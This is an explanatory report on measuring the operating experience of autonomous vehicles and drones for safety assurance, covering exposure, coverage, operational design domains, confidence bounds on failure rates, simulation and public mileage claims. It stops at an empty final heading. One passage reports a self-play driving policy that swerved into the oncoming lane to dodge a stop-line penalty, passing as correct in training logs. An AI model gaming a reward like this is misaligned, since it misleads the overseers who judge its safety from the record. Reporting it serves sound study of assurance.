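# Measuring relevant experience for the assurance of autonomous systems

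## What relevant experience is and why assurance needs it

Relevant experience is the part of an autonomous system's operating record that helps show whether the system will be safe in a particular use. Autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, drones and military robots, perceive their surroundings and choose their own actions, so whoever approves one has to judge in advance how it will behave without a human controlling it. Developers often cite the total miles driven, hours flown or simulated runs completed as evidence. The value of these totals as evidence depends on where and how the system accumulated them.

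Suppose two self-driving cars have each logged a million miles without a serious crash. One drove only on dry motorways, and the other drove in a single city through rain, snow, darkness and rush hours. A regulator must decide whether either may carry passengers in that city with no human at the wheel. The motorway car's record is almost useless for this decision because it rarely encountered pedestrian crossings or parked delivery vans. The city car's record is relevant but may still be insufficient. For example, a safety driver may have taken over whenever snow hid the lane markings, or the developer may have replaced the software last month.

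*Exposure* is the amount of operation logged, in miles, hours, runs or computing time, regardless of what happened during it. The two cars have equal exposure. *Coverage* is the share of a stated set of situations or conditions that a system has met at least once, or a stated number of times. To measure it, an analyst groups operating conditions into *condition classes*, such as rain at night, and counts how many the system has met. If the analyst lists 40 classes for the city and the motorway car has met three of them, its coverage is 7.5%, and another million dry motorway miles would not change that. The analyst can also count *scenarios*, which are described courses of events that a system must handle, such as a car cutting in ahead. *Relevant experience* is exposure that bears on a safety claim because its conditions, system version and degree of human supervision match those of the intended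 use.

### Why testers cannot try everything

A tester can try every input to a light switch, but Musa and Ackerman (1989) explained in *Quantifying Software Validation* that this fails for all but trivial software because the possible input combinations outnumber any feasible set of tests by many orders of magnitude. A program that reads only 1,000 bits has 2^1000 possible inputs, roughly 10^301, and a single camera image contains far more than 1,000 bits.

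Grouping inputs into condition classes helps, but it can still leave too many classes to test thoroughly. Eight factors (weather, light, road type, traffic density and so on) with five levels each give 390,625 combinations. One hour in each would take about 45 years of continuous driving, and each hour would sample only a few of the scenarios possible in its combination.

Engineers usually interpolate between the conditions they test. A steel beam that holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes will hold 15. The statistical method called design of experiments extends this to many factors at once. The tester picks a limited number of test points and fits a model that fills in the space between them. Musa and Ackerman pointed out that interpolation can fail for software, because a successful run and a failed run may differ by only one input bit out of thousands.

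The problem is greater for autonomous systems. *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (Tate, 2019) is a briefing on test and evaluation from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. It gives two reasons why design of experiments is not enough on its own. Testers do not know all the relevant factors, and they cannot assume that behaviour changes smoothly between test points. A drone that holds its course in winds of 10 and 20 knots might lose it at 14 if its software switches at that wind speed from one way of estimating airspeed to another.

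Testers can search for such places. Tate described a planning tool from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that fits a statistical model to simulations of the autonomy software, finds the regions where performance changes steeply, and concentrates further tests there. The tool helps only with factors that somebody has included in the simulation, so it misses any that nobody thought of.

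Musa and Ackerman's solution was to sample the input space instead of trying to cover it. Testers choose test cases in proportion to how often each kind of input will occur in use, record how long the software runs between failures, and estimate a *failure rate*, the expected number of failures of a stated kind per mile, hour or run. Since any record is finite, they also compute an *upper confidence bound*, the highest failure rate compatible with the record at a stated confidence, usually 95%.

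Musa and Ackerman's worked example shows how much a raw test log can differ from the failure rate it is used to estimate. Testers had recorded 98 failures in about 11 hours of processor time, or nearly nine an hour, yet the best estimate of the failure rate was 0.85 an hour, with an upper confidence bound of 1.47. The estimate was lower because it included two corrections. Programmers had repaired faults as the tests exposed them, so the software had changed by the end of the log. The testers had also left out repetitive cases, so an hour of testing exercised the software about as much as two hours of use. Both corrections rest on assumptions, since the analysts had to choose a model of how repairs lower the failure rate and supply the factor of two themselves. Without the corrections, though, the recorded rate would not have applied to the repaired software or to the conditions in which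 it would be used.

### What an argument from experience has to establish

Engineers present evidence of this kind in an *assurance case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is dependable enough for a stated use. When the claim is safety, they call it a *safety case*. The argument is indispensable because, as Tate put it, "A pile of evidence is not an argument". A record of a million miles, for example, does not show that a system is dependable enough without an argument linking the record to that claim.

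An argument from experience has to establish what the system logged, what conditions it will face in its intended use, that the two match, and that the record applies to the system the developer now wants to deploy.

A mileage total alone does not show what experience the system logged, so the log also needs to record the conditions of each stretch, the software version, who or what was in control, and every failure. Somebody must decide beforehand what counts as a failure. Leaving out failures is worse than leaving out miles, because it makes the record look better than it is. Musa and Ackerman advised software suppliers to find ways to get customers to report minor failures as well as major ones.

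The conditions of the intended use need separate evidence, from traffic counts, weather records or studies of how people use comparable systems. Test logs are a poor substitute. A robotaxi company's logs, for example, cover routes chosen by its engineers, which may not match the trips passengers will take.

Matching the two means comparing them one condition class at a time, including the human's role. If a safety driver took control 200 times in a million miles, the driver and the car produced the crash-free record together, but the driverless service will have only the car. Tate asserted that real-time teaming between people and machines needs a more sophisticated assurance case than full autonomy, because the human multiplies the states that the combined system can be in.

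Whether the record applies to the present system depends mostly on what has changed. In its 2016 *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, asked manufacturers for a new safety assessment whenever a software or hardware update materially changed, for example, the speeds, road types, places or weather in which a vehicle could drive itself. An update can also change the vehicle's behaviour without changing any of these. That risk is most obvious with a *learned component*, a part of the system that developers train on data instead of programming by hand, because retraining may change its responses in situations that nobody intended to affect.

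A gap at any of these points weakens the case without proving the system unsafe. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-argument templates for Dstl, the British defence research laboratory, divide a case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. They ask its writers to search for *defeaters*, reasons why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt it. One of their examples of an undercutting defeater is insufficient test coverage. If the motorway car had struck pedestrians on a trial run in town, that would rebut the claim that it is safe for city use. Its actual record includes very few pedestrians, which undercuts the claim because the regulator cannot tell how well the car would perform in cities.

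Even a well-matched record has limits. Tate argued that a convincing case needs evidence about how a system reaches its decisions as well as about the results, because "the reasons extrapolate to situations that will not be explicitly tested". His example was PilotNet, an Nvidia neural network that steers a car directly from camera images. An analysis of which pixels mattered to its output showed that the network relied on features that mark the road's edges and hardly at all on the road surface. Miles of good steering would not have revealed this, and it matters as soon as the car reaches a road whose edges look different.

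### The boundary of use and the frequencies inside it

One tool for describing the conditions of use comes from road-vehicle engineering. The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as road types, weather, speeds and times of day. The term entered the standard vocabulary with *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. This was a revision of J3016, the document that defines the levels of driving automation. The 2014 edition had relied on the term "driving mode", meaning a type of driving such as merging onto an expressway or crawling in a jam. The revision made ODD the preferred term for many of those uses and added limits of geography, environment, traffic, speed and time. For example, a system might work only inside a military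 base, only below 25 mph or only in daylight.

The 2018 wording refers to operating conditions, including the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics, and no longer mentions driving modes. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, reproduces this wording. In its 2016 policy, NHTSA asked manufacturers to define an ODD for each automated system and to design tests to check that the system operates safely within it.

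An ODD specifies whether a condition such as rain at night is included, but it need not state how often that condition will occur. The *operational profile*, an older concept from software engineering at AT&T Bell Laboratories, gives the frequency of each condition in actual use. Musa and Ackerman defined it as a specification of a program's inputs and their relative frequencies, and Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, called it "a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". In teaching slides, Musa (1999) gave the start of a profile for a telephone system. Answered voice calls without a pager made up 0.18 of its operations, unanswered ones 0.17 and fax calls 0.15, which together accounted for half of all use.

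A hypothetical example shows what the frequencies add. Two cities lie within the same ODD, which permits driving by day or night, in dry weather or rain. The same car will serve both cities, with the same failure rate in each class of conditions.

| Condition class | Share of miles, drier city | Share of miles, wetter city | Failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 60% | 45% | 1 |
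| Dry, night | 25% | 20% | 2 |
| Rain, day | 10% | 20% | 3 |
| Rain, night | 5% | 15% | 20 |

The overall failure rate is the sum of each class's share multiplied by its failure rate. For the drier city that is 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 1.0 = 2.4 failures per million miles. For the wetter city it is 0.45 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 3.0 = 4.45, or 85% more, even though the car and its ODD are the same. A developer who measured 2.4 in the drier city and quoted it for the wetter one would therefore understate the failure rate there.

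This is also why hours and miles easily mislead as units of experience. Musa and Ackerman chose execution time as their basic measure because it reflects the strain on the software, provided that the inputs are drawn at random from the operational profile. Without that condition, execution time measures only how long the software ran.

Profiles are harder to draw up for a car than for a telephone exchange, because an exchange can count the calls its customers place, whereas a car's conditions depend on the weather and other road users. Rare conditions cause the most difficulty. According to a background paper in the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999), a description of use must include infrequent and exceptional cases as well as typical ones. But testing strictly in proportion to use gives a rare condition very few tests. An event that occurs once in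 100,000 miles will turn up about ten times in a million miles of testing, however dangerous it is.

### Licences that widen as the evidence grows

If a record supports a claim only for the conditions it matches, permission to operate can be limited to those conditions too. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) developed this idea in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, written at the Institute for Defense Analyses for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. They started from the driver's licence, which permits someone to drive certain vehicles on public roads for certain purposes. Driving a motorcycle or a bus requires a separate licence. The licensing authority relies on mixed evidence, such as the applicant's age, a training course, a road test and any previous licence history, and does not claim to have proved that the driver will never crash. They proposed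 that an autonomous system should likewise get permission for stated missions, in stated environments, under a stated concept of operations.

The main example is a reconnaissance drone that plans its own flight paths. Suppose development shows that high winds are its biggest weakness. Wind pushes the drone off its intended path and spoils its estimates of its own air and ground speed, so it has trouble avoiding collisions near trees, buildings and utility poles. The authority would first license it for light winds over flat terrain. It would then grant separate licences for heavier winds and for obstructed terrain, but not for both at once, and would license general operations last. The middle stage matters because a drone can cope with wind in open country and with buildings in still air yet fail when it meets the two together, so a record of handling each separately does not show that it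 can handle the combination.

Tate and colleagues would accept several kinds of evidence, including formal methods (mathematical proofs about the design), test performance, comparison of actual with ideal behaviour, earlier certification of related claims, and details of the system's operational history "in similar contexts". They wanted developers to field a system early under a narrow licence, provided that it was already useful, and to use the field data to support a wider one. Modifying the design can invalidate the arguments behind an existing licence, so each change takes effort both to make and to re-license. A system that keeps learning in service would need re-licensing periodically, or whenever monitoring showed its decisions drifting from the standard.

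Tate and colleagues offered the framework as a proposal and acknowledged that progress to date was insufficient to support fielding autonomous systems that can learn. They wrote that even the literature on safety, the most advanced part of the field, offered few concrete mechanisms for building the arguments. They also gave no way to measure "similar", although the value of an operating history as evidence depends mostly on what counts as similar.

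It is also hard to justify widening a licence from field data alone, because a drone licensed only for light winds collects data only in light winds. Thousands of flights could show how its speed estimates worsen between a calm and the strongest wind permitted, but extending that curve into heavier winds requires the assumption of smooth behaviour that Tate later warned against. At least some of the evidence for the wider licence has to come from conditions outside the narrow one, through simulation, test flights or operation under close human control. Tate and colleagues expected developers to keep testing after fielding and to combine the results with field data.

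## What counts of miles, hours and compute can prove

Even when a record matches the intended use exactly, its length limits what it can prove. A car that has driven 1,000 miles without a crash might still crash every 5,000 miles on average, because a car with that crash rate would drive 1,000 miles without crashing about 82% of the time. Statisticians can calculate how long a record must be to support a given claim, but they first need a unit for counting exposure.

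### What each unit records

| Unit | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far the system travelled | Time spent stationary, and how many difficult situations each mile contained |
| Operating hours | How long the system ran | How much it had to do in that time |
| Demands | How often the system had to perform a particular task | Failures at other times, and how hard each task was |
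| Simulated distance | How far the software drove in a model of the world | Whatever the model omits or gets wrong |
| Training steps | How many decisions or examples the learning algorithm processed | Whether the decisions were good, and how much they differed from one another |
| Compute | How much calculation the developer's hardware performed | How much experience went into the calculation |

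The best unit depends on how the danger arises. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) recommended a failure rate over time for a system that continuously controls something dangerous. For a system that acts only when something else goes wrong, such as a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, it recommended the probability of failure per demand. A shutdown system could run for 20 years without a fault because it was never needed.

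They also suggested counting flights instead of hours for flight-control computers, because the risk is highest at take-off and landing. Ten one-hour flights total the same number of hours as one ten-hour flight but include ten times as many take-offs and landings.

### The bound from a failure-free record

Suppose a car has driven n miles without a failure, and let p be its probability of failing in any one mile. The probability of n failure-free miles in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

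(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

A million failure-free miles give an upper bound of three failures per million miles. A car with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing this record. The true rate may be far below three, but the record is too short to show it.

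The 3 comes from the choice of 95% confidence. At 99% it becomes 4.6, and at 50% it drops to 0.7. Kalra and Paddock (2016) noted in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components. The same data give a bound more than six times larger at 99% confidence than at 50%, so readers can't interpret a developer's bound without its confidence level.

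Failures raise the bound. The 3.0 becomes 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two, so after a single failure the developer needs 58% more miles to support the same claim. Restarting the count after each crash and quoting only the latest crash-free stretch would invalidate the calculation, because even a dangerous car will eventually have a long one.

In July 2026, Tesla's AI chief said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026). Dividing 3 by 380,000 gives an upper bound of 7.9 notable incidents per million miles. Kalra and Paddock put the rate of reported crashes on US roads at 1.9 per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about a 49% chance of covering 380,000 miles without a reported crash. The robotaxis may be much safer than human drivers, but this record is too short to distinguish them from average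 ones. The bound also covers only the incidents that Tesla considers notable.

### The assumptions behind the bound

In the formula, every mile has the same chance of failure. Real miles differ, but the bound still holds for the average failure rate if the logged miles are a random sample of the miles driven in actual use. It does not hold if the risk changes over time, for example because sensors wear out or other drivers learn to cut in front of a cautious car. Butler and Finelli (1993) pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that when the failure probability changes, testers have the harder task of estimating it for each point in a mission.

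The formula also treats failures as independent. A thousand robotaxis in one city run the same software and meet the same weather, so a storm that causes one to fail may cause hundreds to fail. If the fleet drives a million miles in a month with two storms, those miles give evidence about ordinary driving but include only two trials of how a storm affects the fleet.

The system must also stay the same throughout the record. Littlewood and Strigini noted that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, which could make the system worse by any amount. They saw only one way to gain confidence in a repair, which was to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure arise from it. Strictly, n should return to zero at every update unless the developer has separate evidence that the update did no harm.

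Finally, the conditions must match those of actual use, and the formula does not account for a mismatch. It gives the motorway car and the city car described earlier the same bound, three serious crashes per million miles. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody yet knew how to convert a result from one environment to another.

### The mileage needed for a comparison with human drivers

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars, using US crash figures for 2013 as the benchmark. The first of their three questions was how far the cars would have to drive without a failure to show that their failure rate was no higher than that of human drivers. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so n is 3.0 divided by 1.09 per 100 million, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

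Real fleets do have failures, so the second question was how many miles it would take to estimate the failure rate to within 20%. The standard deviation of a count of x failures is roughly √x, so the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x as a share of the estimate. That margin falls to 0.2 at 96 failures. At the human fatality rate, a fleet would be expected to drive 8.8 billion miles before reaching 96 deaths.

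The third question was how many miles it would take to show that the cars were safer than human drivers, if their true failure rate was 20% lower. Kalra and Paddock wanted 95% confidence and an 80% chance that the test would detect the difference. For deaths, this would take 11 billion miles. If the failure rate were only 5% lower, it would take 215 billion.

| Miles needed to… | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
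|---|---|---|---|
| show a rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| show that a rate 20% lower is lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety". They called their figures optimistic because they had treated the human rate as fixed and known. The death rate had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles, and many crashes go unreported. Adding an estimate of unreported crashes raises the human crash rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles, which would make the same robotaxi record look about twice as good by comparison.

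When they wrote, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari, 2026) reports that Waymo, the successor to Google's project, had passed 200 million by December 2026, which is more than every threshold in the table for injuries and crashes. That is enough to test those outcomes statistically, although the first row applies only to a fleet that has had no failures. It is not enough to do the same for deaths, because even a fleet with none in 200 million miles could claim only that its rate was below 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is higher than the human rate.

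### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation has much stricter targets. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the most quoted one allows a civil airliner fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, excluding software faults. They did not think this target unreasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

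To show with 95% confidence that a system meets the aviation benchmark of at most one failure per billion hours, it must run for 3 billion hours without failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running continuously would take 342 years, and the software could not be changed in that time. Human driving on US roads results in about 270 deaths per billion hours, assuming an average speed of 25 mph. A road fleet can approach the mileage needed to test for deaths because this benchmark is much less demanding than the aviation one.

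Littlewood and Strigini preferred to calculate how long a system that has not yet failed is likely to continue without failing. They used Bayesian statistics, which combine an observer's prior belief with the evidence. If the observer starts with no information about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without failure, the probability of at least t more hours without failure is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of running for another 1,000 and a 95% chance of running for another 53. To have an even chance of running for a billion more hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years.

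A stronger prior belief would shorten the test, but most of the confidence would then come from that belief. In one example, an observer who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only 1,000, must essentially believe in the million hours before the test begins.

A developer might try to justify such a belief by citing its success with earlier products. If all n of its previous products met their targets and the new one is comparable, Littlewood and Strigini estimate the probability that it will also succeed as (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that probability is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new product will miss its target. This is useful evidence for an ordinary product but far too weak to support a one-in-a-billion claim.

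Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, reached a similar conclusion for a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than one failure per billion hours. They calculated that testers running one copy of such a system would wait about 1.1 million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

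They then considered whether testers could save time by fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from an experiment in which one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. If the fitted trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years.

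Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so later faults take longer to find and matter less. In Littlewood and Strigini's example of testing a command-and-control system, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

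Counting demands (inputs the system must respond to) instead of hours can make the testing time practical, but only for slow systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that, if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with ten inputs per second would need 1.1 million years of testing to meet their target, while a system with one input per day would need 1.3 years. Flight-control software is a fast system, and so is driving software, which has to react to new sensor data many times a second. Butler and Finelli also warned that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that testers need time to check whether each answer is right.

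Statistical testing can still be useful for more modest targets. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends it for validating software at the standard's most demanding safety level, but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

### Simulated distance and training compute

A simulator can produce these distances in days. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a driving simulator built at Apple that simulates 7.2 million km of driving per hour on a single computer with eight graphics processors, at a cost of less than $5 per million km. At that rate, Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would take about two and a half days and cost roughly $2,200.

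The Apple researchers used Gigaflow to train a *policy*, the neural network that chooses a vehicle's actions. The policy learned through *self-play*, which is trial and error in traffic made up of copies of itself. It received rewards for reaching its destination and penalties for collisions, leaving the road or running red lights. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days.

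This total counts distance driven in training, and it is weak evidence of how well the finished policy drives. Training changes the policy continually, so earlier versions, which often drove badly, covered almost all of the 1.6 billion km. After 100 million training steps, vehicles in a test where several lanes had to merge into one left their lanes and crashed. They merged reliably only after 100 billion steps, by which point the policy had driven about 90 million km. The researchers also made some simulated drivers reckless so that the others would learn to cope with them.

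The driving was also less varied than the distance suggests. The eight training maps contained only 136 km of road, so the simulated traffic passed over each kilometre almost 12 million times on average. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues added variety by stretching and flipping the maps and by randomising traffic lights, vehicle sizes and driving styles. But the learning algorithm still discarded about 80% of the steps because the policy would have learned almost nothing from them. Most of these steps were ordinary driving, such as following a straight road between junctions.

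The evidence about the finished policy comes from tests after training. The policy outperformed the best earlier systems on the independent simulated benchmarks CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. In nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and the researchers attributed all of them to faulty starting positions, sensor noise or other road users. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and they judged five of these to be avoidable and the policy's fault.

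These results are good, but the tests cover only a tiny fraction of the amount of driving done in training. Each nuPlan or Waymax scenario lasts 8 to 14 seconds and covers less than 100 metres. Together they amount to at most 176 hours and about 4,500 km. The CARLA routes are longer, but they differ less from training than the other two benchmarks do, because the training maps were variants of CARLA's own.

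Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also ran a longer simulation, in which the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. Unlike the training total, this figure describes the finished policy. But the researchers made conditions easier than in training by reducing the random disturbances, letting the policy act more often and setting every driver to put safety first. The result therefore shows how rarely the policy has an incident under these easier conditions, when all the other drivers are copies of it that drive cautiously.

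The researchers acknowledged that they worked entirely in simulation and largely left out perception. Their policy received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles as numbers, whereas a real car has to work them out from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes this as a limitation of earlier self-play research on driving and extends the method to simulated camera images. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises Gigaflow for using only synthetic maps and the same dynamics for all road users. Gigaflow did vary how strongly each vehicle responded to its controls, but even pedestrian-sized agents followed a simplified model of a steered vehicle.

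Later research gives more reasons not to treat training effort as a measure of competence. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two networks of different designs on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Each trained for 8 to 10 days on one graphics processor of the same type. The first network processed 630 years of driving and the second processed 57. On three sets of CARLA routes, the first scored 30, 27 and 18 out of 100, and the second scored 29, 17 and 23. Similar compute produced very different amounts of experience, and the network with more experience did not consistently score higher. The comparison does not isolate the effect of experience, because the designs also differed.

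The same experiment shows how a training log can mislead. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations by the network with 57 years of experience. They attributed most to a difference between the training rules and CARLA's rules. In about 16% of the violations, though, the car had swerved into the oncoming lane to get around the stop line. The training simulator penalised cars only for crossing the line, which did not extend across the oncoming lane. Anyone relying on a log of penalties would therefore have counted each of these manoeuvres as a red light handled correctly.

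More training may also fail to prepare a policy for unfamiliar traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares how policies trained by self-play perform among copies of themselves and among vehicles that follow a standard rule-based model. Training for up to 100 billion steps did not close the performance gap. According to the study, Gigaflow's varied driving styles reduce this problem, which suggests that the variety of the training traffic matters as well as the amount.

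### Totals quoted in public

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that roughly 10 billion miles of training data may be needed for safe unsupervised driving at scale (Teslarati, *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles*, 2026). His reason was the "long tail" of rare and complicated situations that the system has to learn from experience. This is a forecast of how much data the training will need, so reaching the number would not show that the training had worked.

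The miles come from customers using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which drives the car while a human watches and takes over when necessary. According to Teslarati, the annual total grew from about 6 million miles in 2021 to 4.25 billion in 2025. According to Agent009's *Tesla Logs 10 Billion Miles Using Full Service Driving*, the fleet was adding about 29 million miles a day by late April 2026, and the cumulative total passed 10 billion in early May. At that pace, the fleet would have added almost 5 billion more by 21 October, when Lambert's *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (2026) reported that Tesla was aiming to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, and only by adding those cars to its geographically limited robotaxi fleet. Passing the 10-billion-mile target had evidently not been enough for Tesla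 to release the feature everywhere.

With 10 billion miles, chance variation is no longer the main problem. *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里* (每日新闻摘录, 2026), a Chinese news digest, cites figures from Tesla's safety page of one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD in use, against one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. If the FSD rate applied to all 10 billion miles, there would have been about 1,900 major collisions, enough to estimate the rate to within 5%. But that rate measures the software and an attentive human together, averaged over every software version since 2021. The digest also reports that industry experts criticized Tesla for counting crashes differently from NHTSA. More miles of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without fixing these problems.

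Tesla's robotaxi figures are closer to the intended use but harder to interpret. According to 每日新闻摘录, the Austin fleet had driven about 800,000 miles and reported 14 accidents by February 2026. That is 17.5 accidents per million miles, with an upper bound of about 27. The 17.5 figure is nine times the human rate based on Kalra and Paddock's reported crashes, and less than five times the human rate if their estimate of unreported crashes is included. Five months later, Tesla claimed about 380,000 unsupervised miles with no notable incidents. That mileage is lower than the February total, so it must exclude many of the earlier miles, and "notable" may exclude some of the accidents.

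In December 2026 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari noted that it was unclear whether this included supervised driving or tests from before the service opened. If all 10 million miles were unsupervised and free of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for unsupervised driving would be 0.3 per million miles, but it would rise to 3 per million if only one million of the miles were unsupervised.

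## Measuring how much of the operating conditions a system has met

A fleet's total mileage does not show how many kinds of situation it met. According to *Autonomous Systems Assurance* (2016), a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, engineers can assure an autonomous system only if they can measure its input space and show that their tests adequately cover real-world conditions. The usual measure is coverage, the share of the situations a system should have met that it did meet. Logs record the situations it met, but they don't list those it should have met, so somebody has to write that list.

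The coverage figure depends on the list of classes as well as on the driving. If the analyst in the earlier example had merged some of the classes that the motorway car never met, leaving 20 classes instead of 40, the same miles would have given 15% coverage instead of 7.5%.

### Listing the conditions

Standards bodies publish taxonomies to make these lists more uniform. BSI's PAS 1883 (2020) and ISO 34503 (2023) both divide an ODD into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). For each heading, a developer states which values the system can handle.

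Layered scene models organise much the same material around a single place and moment. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) describes the six-layer model from PEGASUS, a German research project, as the most widely adopted structured model of an ODD for scenario-based testing. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Layer | What it might contain at one junction |
|---|---|
| Road geometry | Three roads meeting in a T |
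| Road furniture and rules | A give-way sign |
| Temporary modifications | Cones closing one lane |
| Moving objects | A cyclist turning left |
| Environmental conditions | Rain at dusk |
| Digital information | A roadworks warning sent to the car by radio |

An analyst who considered only roads, traffic and weather would leave two of these rows empty, and seeing the empty rows would prompt the analyst to check again.

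The list is still long when it is divided into layers. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) adapts the layered model to trains that must detect obstacles on the line. It describes a stretch of track as a sequence of parts, each with a length class, a curvature class and a bend to the left or right. If there were four length classes and four curvature classes, each part could take 32 forms, and a track of five parts could take about 33.6 million. Including signals, level crossings or fog would increase the number further.

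Some combinations on a list cannot occur. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, distinguish an ODD's taxonomy, which gives the parameters and their ranges, from its *ontology*, which describes how the parameters constrain one another. For instance, a car's tightest turn depends on its speed. Without an ontology, the denominator includes impossible situations, such as a hairpin bend taken at motorway speed, so coverage can never reach 100%.

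### Lists derived from data and lists with frequencies

Experts usually write the ODD early in development. Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, tried to derive it from recorded operation instead. Their method treats each recorded state of the system as a point and places a smooth bump around it, with a height of 1 at the point and falling towards 0 with distance. Points in densely recorded regions get wider bumps. For any new condition x, the method combines the heights αᵢ(x) of all the bumps into one score:

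α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

The condition counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The researchers used held-out records to set the threshold so that the ODD would wrongly exclude at most a chosen share of genuine operating conditions.

They tested the method on two parts of an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system, one that gives vertical advice and one that gives horizontal advice. The intended ODD was already known, so they could check the derived one against it. With a threshold meant to exclude 10% of genuine conditions, over 99% of the test conditions that the method placed inside the ODD belonged there. But it found only 59% of the conditions that belonged in the vertical system's ODD and 46% of those in the horizontal system's. The recorded states (622,110 for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal) did not cover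 large parts of the intended ODD.

This makes a data-derived ODD a poor denominator for measuring the coverage of the data that produced it, because coverage would be close to 100% however narrow the record was. Comparing the derived ODD with one that experts wrote is more useful, because the difference shows which conditions are missing from the record. The 59% and 46% are rough coverage figures of this kind, and they are probably too high, since the researchers placed half of their test conditions close to recorded states.

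The same experiments show why testers should not assume that a record covers everything between its extremes. Christensen and colleagues removed one region from the vertical system's data and drew the tightest convex boundary (one with no dents or holes) around the rest. It wrongly enclosed 55% of the points from the missing region. Their own method enclosed 4.2%, or 0.55% once they had specified which points to exclude. They also warned that a derived ODD shows where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. If an aircraft repeatedly flew in dangerous conditions, the derived ODD will include them.

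Wiesbrock kept the expert's list but added a probability to each class. A full table of how every condition depends on every other would be too large to maintain, so his method uses only the frequency of each condition by itself and a description of the main dependencies, such as summer days being warmer. An algorithm fills in the rest. The result is an operational profile attached to an ODD, which lets an analyst calculate coverage by share of use as well as by share of classes.

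The two can differ a great deal. Suppose that, in the two hypothetical cities described earlier, the car has driven in every condition class except rain at night. It has met three of the four classes, or 75%. Those three classes account for 95% of miles in the drier city and 85% in the wetter one. But rain at night produces 42% of the failures in the drier city and 67% in the wetter one. Neither percentage reflects this, because neither takes account of how dangerous the missing class is.

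### Counting the situations met

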